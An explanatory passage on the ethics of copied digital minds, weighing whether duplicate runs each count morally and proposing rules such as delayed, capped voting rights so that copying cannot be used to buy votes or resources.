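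Counting every run separately also has a problem. Some computers do each calculation twice to catch errors, and it is hard to believe that switching on this feature would double Ana's pain. Perhaps two runs count separately only if they can diverge, as nearly all copies soon would in practice.

*Replication Ethics* (2017) connects the moral weight of copies with the value people place on diversity. If variety matters, the thousandth near-identical Ana adds less to the world than the first. This may be a good reason not to create her, but it doesn't justify ignoring her pain once she exists.

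Claims to money and power need different treatment, because granting them leaves less for others. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, warn that mass-produced digital minds could have superhumanly strong claims to resources and influence. If governments divided resources equally per head, digital minds could increase their combined share by copying themselves.

If every copy of an emulated person could vote, a candidate could gain votes by paying for copies. If the cost of running an emulation fell to $28 an hour, running 10,000 copies for the day of an election would cost less than $7 million, and the candidate could copy someone whose vote was certain. Dividing one vote among all of a person's copies would prevent this, but it would be unfair to copies who had lived apart for 30 years, with different jobs and opinions, and still had only a fraction of a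 vote each.

A better rule might give a new copy a share of the original's vote at first and a full vote after 18 years, the wait most countries impose on children. Rich people could still gain votes by making copies years in advance, so the rule would also have to limit how many copies of one person could qualify. Neither the wait nor the limit would need to apply to protection from cruelty.
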